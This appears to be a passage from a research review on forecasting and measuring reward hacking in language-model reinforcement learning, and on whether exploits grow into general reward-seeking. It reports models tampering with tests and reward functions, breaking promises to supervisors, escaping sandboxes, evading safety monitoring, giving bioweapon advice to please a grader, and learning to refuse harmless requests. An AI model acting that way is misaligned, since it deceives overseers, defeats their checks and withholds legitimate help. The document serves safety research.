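The paper fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line to larger numbers of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in a million (10^−6) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third again to about −2.7 for 10,000 queries, and again to about −1.8 for 100,000. Those exponents correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

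To test this, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude because some forecasts were far off. With 1,000 test queries, the average error fell to about 1.3 orders. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

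The paper also forecasts the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour if the model answers each query once. This equals the chance that a run samples an exploit at least once when rates differ between prompts. A developer could measure exploit rates on 1,000 training prompts and extrapolate to the full set. The extrapolation might show that a few untested prompts are likely to have much higher rates.

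Those rates are harder to measure for exploits. Most of the paper's tests calculated the probability of one specific sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. An exploit can take thousands of forms, so measuring its rate requires repeated sampling. A smaller experiment in the paper sampled 100 to 500 responses per query, and its forecasts were still fairly accurate. But 500 samples are usually too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from zero.

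More seriously, the method assumes a fixed model and a fixed distribution of queries, but every training update changes the policy. Suppose the forecast correctly gives the starting model's average exploit rate as 1 in 100,000, so that a run of 100,000 rollouts should contain about one exploit. The run could instead contain tens of thousands if the exploit becomes common halfway through, or none if honest solutions displace it early on. A curriculum that leaves the most hackable prompts until the end would also violate the assumption of a fixed query distribution.

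Repeating the forecast at every checkpoint would only partly help. The paper suggests tracking the highest elicitation probability as a live warning during deployment, and a developer could do the same during training. Each new forecast would cover more prompts for the current policy but wouldn't cover later policies, because the line extends over the number of queries, not training time.

Later work has improved the forecasts but mostly keeps the model fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often each query leads to harm, then applies extreme-value theory to queries it hasn't tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that simulations of deployment lose resolution when events are rare enough, a gap this approach addresses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes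 the model, fine-tuning it until forecasts of its worst failures become accurate. None of these methods predicts an exploit's rate after another hundred updates of training on a flawed reward.

### Questioning the model during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a warning sign that appears in training before hacking becomes common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 3,200 programming problems with incomplete tests. The model could cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, making the program exit early, or adding a file that interferes with the testing tool.

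At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions. They asked the model whether each solution solved the problem, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass them without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of cheating solutions for which all three answers received at least 4.

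The model became able to judge correctness first, at around training step 27. It could predict what the tests would accept by about step 47 and explain the exploits by about step 103. The warning score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate reached 25% and stayed there, at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, so the exact lead may not carry over to other runs, although nearby thresholds gave the same order of events.

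The score also added information that the current hack rate didn't provide. Among checkpoints where the model hacked in less than 5% of rollouts, those with a high score reached an average of 37% 20 steps later, while those with a low score reached 5%. Checkpoints with a low score that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of rollouts reached only 25%. These figures come from 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so they are weaker evidence than 200 separate runs would be.

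This seems to conflict with EleutherAI's finding that exploits came before any reasoning about exploits, but the two studies measured different stages. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, at step 40 the model was already submitting the object that equals anything, and it believed the solution was correct. It treated 82% of the fixed set of cheating solutions as correct at that step, but only 14% by step 200. Plausibly, the policy first samples an exploit by mistake, reward makes the exploit more common, and the model learns along the way why it works. The warning score would then forecast takeoff but come too late to forecast discovery.

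A high score doesn't always mean hacking is about to start. When the researchers switched to the complete tests at step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the score stayed at about 0.73. They restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The score seems to measure how quickly the model could take up an exploit if the reward allowed it. In a related experiment, the researchers blocked two of the three exploits, and the model moved to the remaining one. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more often.

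Scores from different models aren't directly comparable. In the Qwen2.5 family, score and hacking rose together with size. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) ended with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, while the 14-billion-parameter model ended with 0.78 and 65%. But an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, and hacked in only 48% of rollouts. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking without removing the knowledge of how to do it.

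### Exploits that nobody has described

All four methods need an exploit that someone already knows how to detect. SimHack needs labelled hacks, EleutherAI's donor needs exploits to train on, an extreme-value forecast needs a specified behaviour to measure, and Beigi and colleagues need cheating solutions to show the model. EleutherAI adds that even an accurate estimate for one class of exploit wouldn't rule out another class with a higher rate.

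Forecasting a flaw's effects can be useful even when a developer can detect the exploit, because the flaw may be hard to fix. Deng and colleagues argue that closing every loophole gets harder as environments become more complex, and that penalizing detected hacks during training can teach a model to hide them. A forecast would not help with a flaw that nobody had noticed.

Worse, a forecast may count an unknown exploit as progress. Suppose a model in the LeetCode environment found a way to read the hidden tests' expected answers. Its programs would pass those tests without tampering with anything, so SimHack would label them as honest solutions. A simulator fitted to such runs would predict that accuracy would rise and that exploitation would start late or never.

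A better checker would partly solve this. Beigi and colleagues count a solution as a hack if it scores at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. This definition would catch an exploit that nobody had described, as long as the complete tests didn't share the flaw. But a developer with complete tests would normally use them as the reward, unless they were too slow or expensive to run on every rollout, as careful human review is. A check that slow or expensive could cover only a sample, and the 3/n rule limits what a sample can rule out. If reviewers found no exploit in 3,000 rollouts, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 5,300 exploits in a run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's size even if training never made them more common.

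## Whether exploit discovery scales predictably with compute

A developer who plans a run ten times as long may expect more reward hacking in any of three senses: a known exploit may be more likely to become common, the run may find more distinct exploits, or exploits may make up a larger share of rollouts by the end. The last two can differ widely, since a run could sample fifty exploits and end with a policy that uses none of them, or sample only one and end with a policy that uses it in 90% of rollouts.

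The best evidence of predictable scaling is for takeoff, although it comes from small models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues predicted almost exactly how many of their puzzle runs would learn a rare switch when given four or eight times as many rollouts. But more rollouts don't always lead to more hacking. Doubling the length of Wong and colleagues' runs on easy LeetCode problems hardly changed the hacking rate.

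### Counting distinct exploits

A discovery curve shows how many distinct exploits a run has sampled after a given number of rollouts. If exploit i has a fixed rate p_i, the expected number after N rollouts is

D(N) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

Each term is the chance that one exploit has appeared at least once. The shape of the curve depends on how many rare exploits exist. For example, environment A might have ten exploits, each with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Environment B might have the same ten, plus 100 that each have a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 that each have a rate of 1 in 10 million.

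| Rollouts | Expected distinct exploits, A | Expected distinct exploits, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 205 |

These environments would be indistinguishable in a pilot run of 1,000 rollouts, but a million rollouts would uncover about twenty times as many exploits in B as in A.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, helps to show whether a curve is still rising. If each rollout contains at most one exploit, the chance that the next rollout contains a new one is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^N. The expected number of exploits that have appeared exactly once so far is Σ N p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives almost the same sum, so

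chance of a new exploit on the next rollout ≈ (exploits seen exactly once) / (rollouts so far)

After 10,000 rollouts in environment B, an auditor would have found about 21 exploits, ten of them only once. The estimated chance that the next rollout reveals a new exploit is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, so the next 1,000 rollouts should reveal about one more. In environment A, each exploit would have appeared about ten times and probably none just once, so the estimate would be zero.

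The estimate gives the combined probability of the unseen exploits, not their number. In B, about 1,090 exploits remain unseen at that point, and the 999 rarest contribute a tenth of the 0.1%. The estimate is also noisy, since a count of ten is consistent with a true value between about 0.05% and 0.18%. It also depends on which exploits the auditor treats as distinct. If two fake test functions with different variable names count as two exploits, almost every exploit will appear only once.

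### Discovery when the policy changes

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every rollout comes from the same policy. Training breaks this assumption, and the error can go either way.

Suppose training continues in environment B for another 10,000 rollouts, and one of the common exploits suddenly starts appearing in 90% of them. If everything else shrinks in proportion, the chance of finding a new exploit falls to about 0.01%. The pooled data would still contain about eleven exploits seen only once in 20,000 rollouts, which gives an estimate of 0.055%, more than five times too high. The estimate can also be far too low. Before the hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps, nobody could have predicted box surfing by counting their behaviours.

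Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They sampled 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions and had a language model group them by approach, such as exhaustive search or algebra. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question.

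The model may already have had those approaches. Zero in 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also show mathematically that training can produce this pattern just by changing how often a model uses approaches it already has. Either way, an exploit too rare to appear in a sample from the starting model can become easy to find after training on something else.

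In the same study, training did not always make rare behaviour rarer. On most tasks, the trained model solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts than the original did. But on a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved rose from 34% to 51%.

### Finding loopholes in simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a discovery curve during training. Its test bed, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of rules. To make 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to fictional worlds.

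The model proposes a plan in words, and a second language model simulates the outcome and scores it. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch for the loophole and adds it to the next prompt. The main measure is recall, the share of the known amendments or planted fixes that match at least one plan the model found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
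|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Best-of-n | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Each method got 60 rollouts per environment, which for reinforcement learning meant ten updates with six rollouts each. Best-of-n drew all 60 rollouts from the original model at once and, unlike reinforcement learning, got no information from patches. The comparison with best-of-n therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of feedback.

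Repeated prompting is a better control because it used the growing list of patches without changing the model. Training beat it by 18 percentage points on the real regulations, but by only about 5 on the planted loopholes and 1 in the fictional worlds. Patches alone didn't seem to help much, since best-of-n found more than repeated prompting in two of the three sets.

Recall also counts discoveries generously, because a single plan can match several amendments. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets combined several tricks and matched nine of ten. On the real regulations, the first successful plan in each environment accounted for 44 of reinforcement learning's 61 percentage points of recall. Sixty rollouts are also too few to study rare exploits. An exploit must occur in about 5% of a fixed policy's rollouts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60.

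The researchers also extended training from 10 to 100 updates in five environments. The model found loopholes throughout and ended with 12 to 65 per environment, although in three of the five its best score came by update 12. Discovery doesn't appear to have levelled off, but each patch changed the rules and forced the model to look elsewhere. Many later plans also reused an old trick in a form that complied with the patch's wording. In an ordinary run, nobody patches each exploit as it appears, so the model is under much less pressure to find a second one.

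### Laws for learned reward models

Researchers have found smooth scaling laws for a related problem, overoptimization, in which a policy's true performance falls as training raises its score from a learned reward model. The best-known laws come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. Then they optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

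They measured optimization by the KL divergence of the new policy from the original one, the same quantity that a KL penalty limits. With d as the square root of this divergence, the change in gold score was

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on properties of the proxy, such as its size and how much data it was trained on. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

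The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four units. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were accurate up to n = 60,000.

Divergence doesn't measure optimization equally well for every method. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without adding optimization.

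Later studies extended these laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

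√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed divergence. If data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%. Allowing more divergence than the data supports brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how it holds up in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge stories, either with written reasoning or by giving only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges trained better story writers in seven of eight comparisons, according to a larger judge. With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating on that larger judge's scale peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end. (The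 two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be to blame.)

### Why a rare exploit can break a smooth curve

A learned reward model makes small errors on nearly every response. More optimization selects for more of these errors, and the average over thousands of prompts changes gradually. By contrast, a fake test function either appears in the sample or does not.

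A reward model might give its highest score to one worthless kind of response, which the policy produces once in 100,000 attempts. Best-of-1,000 would select it 1% of the time, best-of-60,000 45% of the time and best-of-300,000 95% of the time. A law fitted to data up to best-of-1,000 would miss nearly all the damage. The forecasts by Gao and colleagues worked up to best-of-60,000, which suggests their reward models had no exploit like this at a similar rate.

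The probability of finding the exploit at least once in n samples also follows a smooth curve, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of finding it in a single sample. The curve can be calculated if p is known, but the gold scores at small n contain almost no information about p. The repeated-sampling power laws have the same limitation.

In reinforcement learning, an exploit can take over one run and never spread in another, as happened in Wong and colleagues' runs on easy problems. A smooth curve fitted to the average of such runs could give an intermediate hacking rate that few individual runs have.

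Divergence limits how common an exploit can be. If the exploit starts at 1 in 100,000 on every prompt, a policy that always uses it must have a divergence of at least ln(100,000), or about 11.5. At a divergence of 2, the exploit could appear in at most about 22% of rollouts. This limit is useful, but a policy with a divergence of 2 may also never have sampled the exploit.

### Sigmoid reward curves

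Developers can also forecast the reward itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that reward on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve. With H for GPU-hours, it is

R(H) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (H_mid/H)^B)

R_0 is the starting reward, and A is the reward at which the curve flattens. H_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the reward at 100,000.

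The curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training data. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the results less stable. An exploit with a fairly high starting rate could become common before that period ends.

More importantly, the measured reward includes reward from exploits. An exploit that grows from 1 in 100,000 rollouts to 1 in 100 raises the average pass rate by at most one percentage point. Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error for A, the predicted ceiling, at two points, so the exploit could become a thousand times more common without noticeably affecting the fit. If it then spread to most rollouts, reward might rise well above A. That jump could warn a developer, but only after the exploit had become common. If the exploit was already spreading during the fitted period, its effect would look like faster learning.

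A good fit is also weak evidence of what happens much later in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both the S-curve and a straight line in log compute to runs of 200 updates, or about 1.6 million rollouts, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they extended the runs to 350 updates, one run stayed closer to the straight line and the other levelled off like the S-curve. Predictions held up well in mathematics but less well in coding and planning. The researchers also proved, for a simplified model, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of training. Neither test went much beyond twice the fitted compute, while a developer's final run may be ten or a hundred times larger than the pilot.

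### Hacking rates across models

The remaining claim is that more training raises the final share of hacked rollouts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up code, where they could take shortcuts by reading the grader's files or faking intermediate results. DeepSeek-V3 took these shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so the difference must come from later training.

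The later training of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero differed in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 learned largely from demonstrations, and R1-Zero had none, so the lack of good examples could explain part of the gap. A comparison of two models also isn't enough to determine how hacking changes with each additional million rollouts. In addition, the benchmark tests finished models on new tasks, where they may use exploits they never sampled in training.

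Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o, 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. Khatri and colleagues report that o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. The Claude models don't fit this upward trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 3.9%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero. Thaman classes the older model as more focused on reasoning, which preserves the pattern but doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning either model received.

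Changing the environment affected the exploit rate more than moving from o1 to o3 did. When Thaman restricted file access and made the grading stricter, the average exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success.

Larger models sometimes hack less after training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that read images and text to decide whether a request was safe to answer. A crude reward favoured refusals, so the models learned to refuse harmless requests. The share of hacked responses fell with model size, from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. A reward that also checked the answer lowered the rate at every size, to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

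These results come from different starting policies, so they can't show how a longer run would affect any one model. The larger models may have started with a lower exploit rate, or they may have been better able to earn reward without exploits. The algorithm least prone to hacking also changed with model size. In a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal and −1 for anything else, GRPO was clearly less prone to hacking than its variant DAPO at 2 billion parameters, but at 8 billion, DAPO had the lowest hacking rate of the algorithms tested.

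Rogero reviews other comparisons and finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often. A report by the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. The benchmark *ImpossibleBench* also found that they generally do, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models.

### What else changes as training grows

Few figures on reinforcement learning compute are public, and the most useful ones date from 2025. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 and a similar one from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Later models may have continued this growth, but we can't tell how fast from these figures.

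More compute doesn't produce proportionally more rollouts if each rollout also uses more compute. R1-Zero's run averaged a little over a minute of one GPU's time per rollout. Ten times the compute would produce about 53 million rollouts at that rate, but only R1-Zero's original 5.3 million if each rollout used ten times as much. A larger model uses more compute per token, and a coding agent that works for hours generates far more tokens than a model that answers a mathematics question.

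Developers also need more environments as their models improve. Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time, and developers who do this have to keep finding harder ones. New environments bring new flaws, as Anthropic found in spring 2026.

Developers fix the flaws they discover, sometimes during training. Rogero describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. OpenAI removed the models' access and patched the system in July 2026, but within days the models had found another way to use it. The hacking rate after a patch therefore depends on both the patch and the model's search for a way around it.

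These changes can hide the effect of rollout volume. For example, suppose a developer has 100 flawed environments, each with its own exploit, and each exploit appears an average of 0.1 times per run. One run would find about 10 of the exploits.

The next run has ten times as many rollouts and five times as many environments, with the same share of them flawed. Each environment gets only twice as many rollouts, so the chance of finding the exploit in a flawed environment rises to 18%. But there are now 500 exploits to find, and about 91 are found in the run.

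If the developer repairs 80% of the flawed environments before the second run, that run finds about 18 exploits instead. So the same increase in volume could raise the total ninefold or less than double it, even with the same chance of finding each remaining exploit. An exploit that works in every environment would follow a different pattern, because it would get the full tenfold increase in rollouts.

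To isolate the effect of volume, researchers would have to train the same model in the same environments, with the same flaws, for very different lengths and with many random seeds. They would also have to record every distinct exploit, including those that never became common. The extended SocioHack runs recorded distinct loopholes, but the rules changed during the runs. The longer LeetCode runs tracked only one known exploit in a fixed environment.

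## From found exploits to reward-seeking

A model that has learned fifty reward exploits may have learned fifty separate tricks, or it may have learned a general habit of doing what it predicts its grader will reward. Researchers call this habit reward-seeking when it holds across tasks. The difference matters to a developer who repairs flawed environments, because each repair removes the reward for one trick, but a reward-seeking model would look for another.

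Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as its grader has no flaws.

### From many exploits to one habit

The argument that a larger rollout volume leads to reward-seeking has four steps:

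1. A larger run, with more rollouts and more environments, reinforces more exploits.
2. The exploits differ, but the model finds them in the same way, by attending to how its work will be graded.
3. Training strengthens whatever the rewarded rollouts have in common, so it strengthens this attention.
4. The attention carries over to tasks where the model has never found an exploit.

A larger run doesn't always reinforce more exploits, because honest solutions can displace them. It is also unclear how much a model considers the grader when it finds an exploit, especially at first. In experiments by EleutherAI and by Beigi and colleagues, the early exploits often looked like honest mistakes. Rewarding an honest mistake reinforces the exploit but not reasoning about the grader, because the model did none.

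Models do sometimes reason about graders, though. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. A user asked it for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented more and less hackable environments differently. The model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training, and suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowered the reward it earned.

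If such reasoning comes before an exploit, GRPO will reinforce both, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose 80 environments each have their own exploit, and each exploit succeeds ten times. Each exploit is then reinforced ten times, but a thought that precedes every success, such as "what do the tests check?", is reinforced 800 times. Something similar happened on a small scale in the puzzle runs, where a habit learned on some rules spread to a rule on which it had not appeared before in that run.

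But the same thought also helps with honest work. Reasoning about what the tests check may lead a model to handle an empty list. So a training run could make a model more reward-seeking even if the model never finds an exploit. Højmark and colleagues expect this kind of training to favour reward-seeking in general, since attending to the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward.

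Some evidence suggests that exploits carry over from one kind of task to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%, and training on three kinds of exploit together had larger effects than training on any one. Either closer attention to the grader or a weaker general tendency to work honestly would explain these results.

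### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against assuming that reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward. In policy-gradient training, the algorithm uses reward to update the model's parameters, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. That computation need not involve any idea of reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza may learn to pursue pizza. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

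On this view, a model can find more exploits without coming any closer to pursuing reward. When it fakes a test function and gets full marks, the update makes it more likely to fake test functions again. The update doesn't require the model to represent the score, which it may never have seen, so a model that finds many exploits could learn a separate habit for each one.

Unlike Højmark and colleagues' definition, Turner's includes an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task even if it doesn't explicitly represent reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A large enough collection of habits could perhaps meet Turner's definition without meeting theirs.

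Turner limits the claim to algorithms such as PPO that learn a policy without a model of their environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a counterargument from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, an algorithm that plans by predicting the reward of each option is designed to pursue predicted reward.

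GRPO doesn't plan like this, but a language model can do something similar in its reasoning, because its training data includes text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning. If predicting the grader leads to reward, policy-gradient training will strengthen that behavior too. Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't rule out that it could.

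Turner's later essay *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* addresses reward hacking in language models. A commenter on the essay doubted that o3 would take control of its own reward signal if it could, but still saw a danger in models that want to "solve the task" at all costs, if they count tampering with the tests as solving it. Such a model could be unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer.

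### Measuring reward-seeking

Observing a model often doesn't reveal whether it is reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore change what the model believes about the grader and test whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals. For one copy, the documents claim that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how models behave, so there is nothing for the model to imitate. The measure is

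grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

An earlier version changed only one party's preference at a time, and it failed because models inferred that other parties would want the same thing. Giving the grader and the user conflicting preferences forces the model to choose between them.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

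They then tested four checkpoints from one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Choices among the other three changed much less, so the increase probably wasn't just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

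The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. This time, the documents set task completion against honesty:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and increased about 68-fold at the late one.

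The late checkpoint had been through more rollouts, so this comparison is the closest thing to evidence that reward-seeking grows with rollout volume. But it covers a single run, and the model also became more capable during training. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of finding more exploits from the effect of more training in general.

The measure also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Some people who saw o3's reasoning concluded that it only wanted reward on the current task, which they found less worrying. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied that reasoning disagrees, writing that "we can't tell what it is".

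Højmark and colleagues found a more direct link between exploits and reward-seeking in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models had learned to tamper with the test files. After this training, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned tampering, so learning to tamper seems to have increased something more general. Still, a model loses nothing by switching from loops to comprehensions, and gpt-oss-120b already had a 33-point gap before it learned to tamper.

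### Training on 80 hackable environments

In a much broader experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 reinforcement learning environments from its own production work. Models had exploited some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even when this meant doing harm. In tests where another language model simulated the results of its actions, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked both internal and outside systems. It tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on building biological weapons to score well with a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than both the same model before this training and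 several public Claude models.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems gives figures for one of these simulations. The model had to find a hidden piece of information and could get it only by attacking a simulated version of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The model trained on exploits did this in 38% of runs, and eight production models never did.

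This is good evidence that training on many exploits can make a model generally willing to cheat and do harm for a high score. The advice on biological weapons is especially strong evidence because the model gave it to please a grader, not to make code pass its tests.

This experiment is weaker evidence about rollout volume. All 80 environments could be exploited, whereas in a normal run most environments can't be, and honest work earns most of the reward. Anthropic's published comparison is with models that had no such training, so it doesn't show whether eight environments would have been enough, or whether training ten times longer on one environment would have had the same effect.

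### Two studies with narrower effects

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking led to broad misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, the models hacked consistently, but their misalignment varied. In the four runs where models learned to hack after training on documents about the exploits, their overall misalignment score was between 5.7% and 12.8%. One test accounted for most of that score. The most misaligned run framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of attempts, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of standard questions. The documents had also made two of the four original models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, so the exploits weren't the only cause of the misalignment.

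Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let models find the exploits themselves. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable environments, mostly in software engineering. Both models learned to hack and also hacked more in new environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. But Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no other misalignment, even when a model learned to hack despite being told during training that hacking was completely unacceptable.

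| Study | Exploits in training | What spread |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 production environments | attacks on simulated systems, tampering with reward, evading monitors |
| Golechha and colleagues | three exploits in programming problems | some misalignment, mostly framing a colleague |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | many exploits, mostly in software engineering | hacking in some new environments |

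A model that isn't more widely misaligned could still seek reward, since it could care a great deal about its grader without wanting to harm anyone. Yudelson and Ivanov's evidence against a general drive for reward is that their models made little effort to get it. In one maze test, the model could have found and exploited the file that calculated its reward, but it rarely looked. When it did look, it found the file and exploited it. They conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them.

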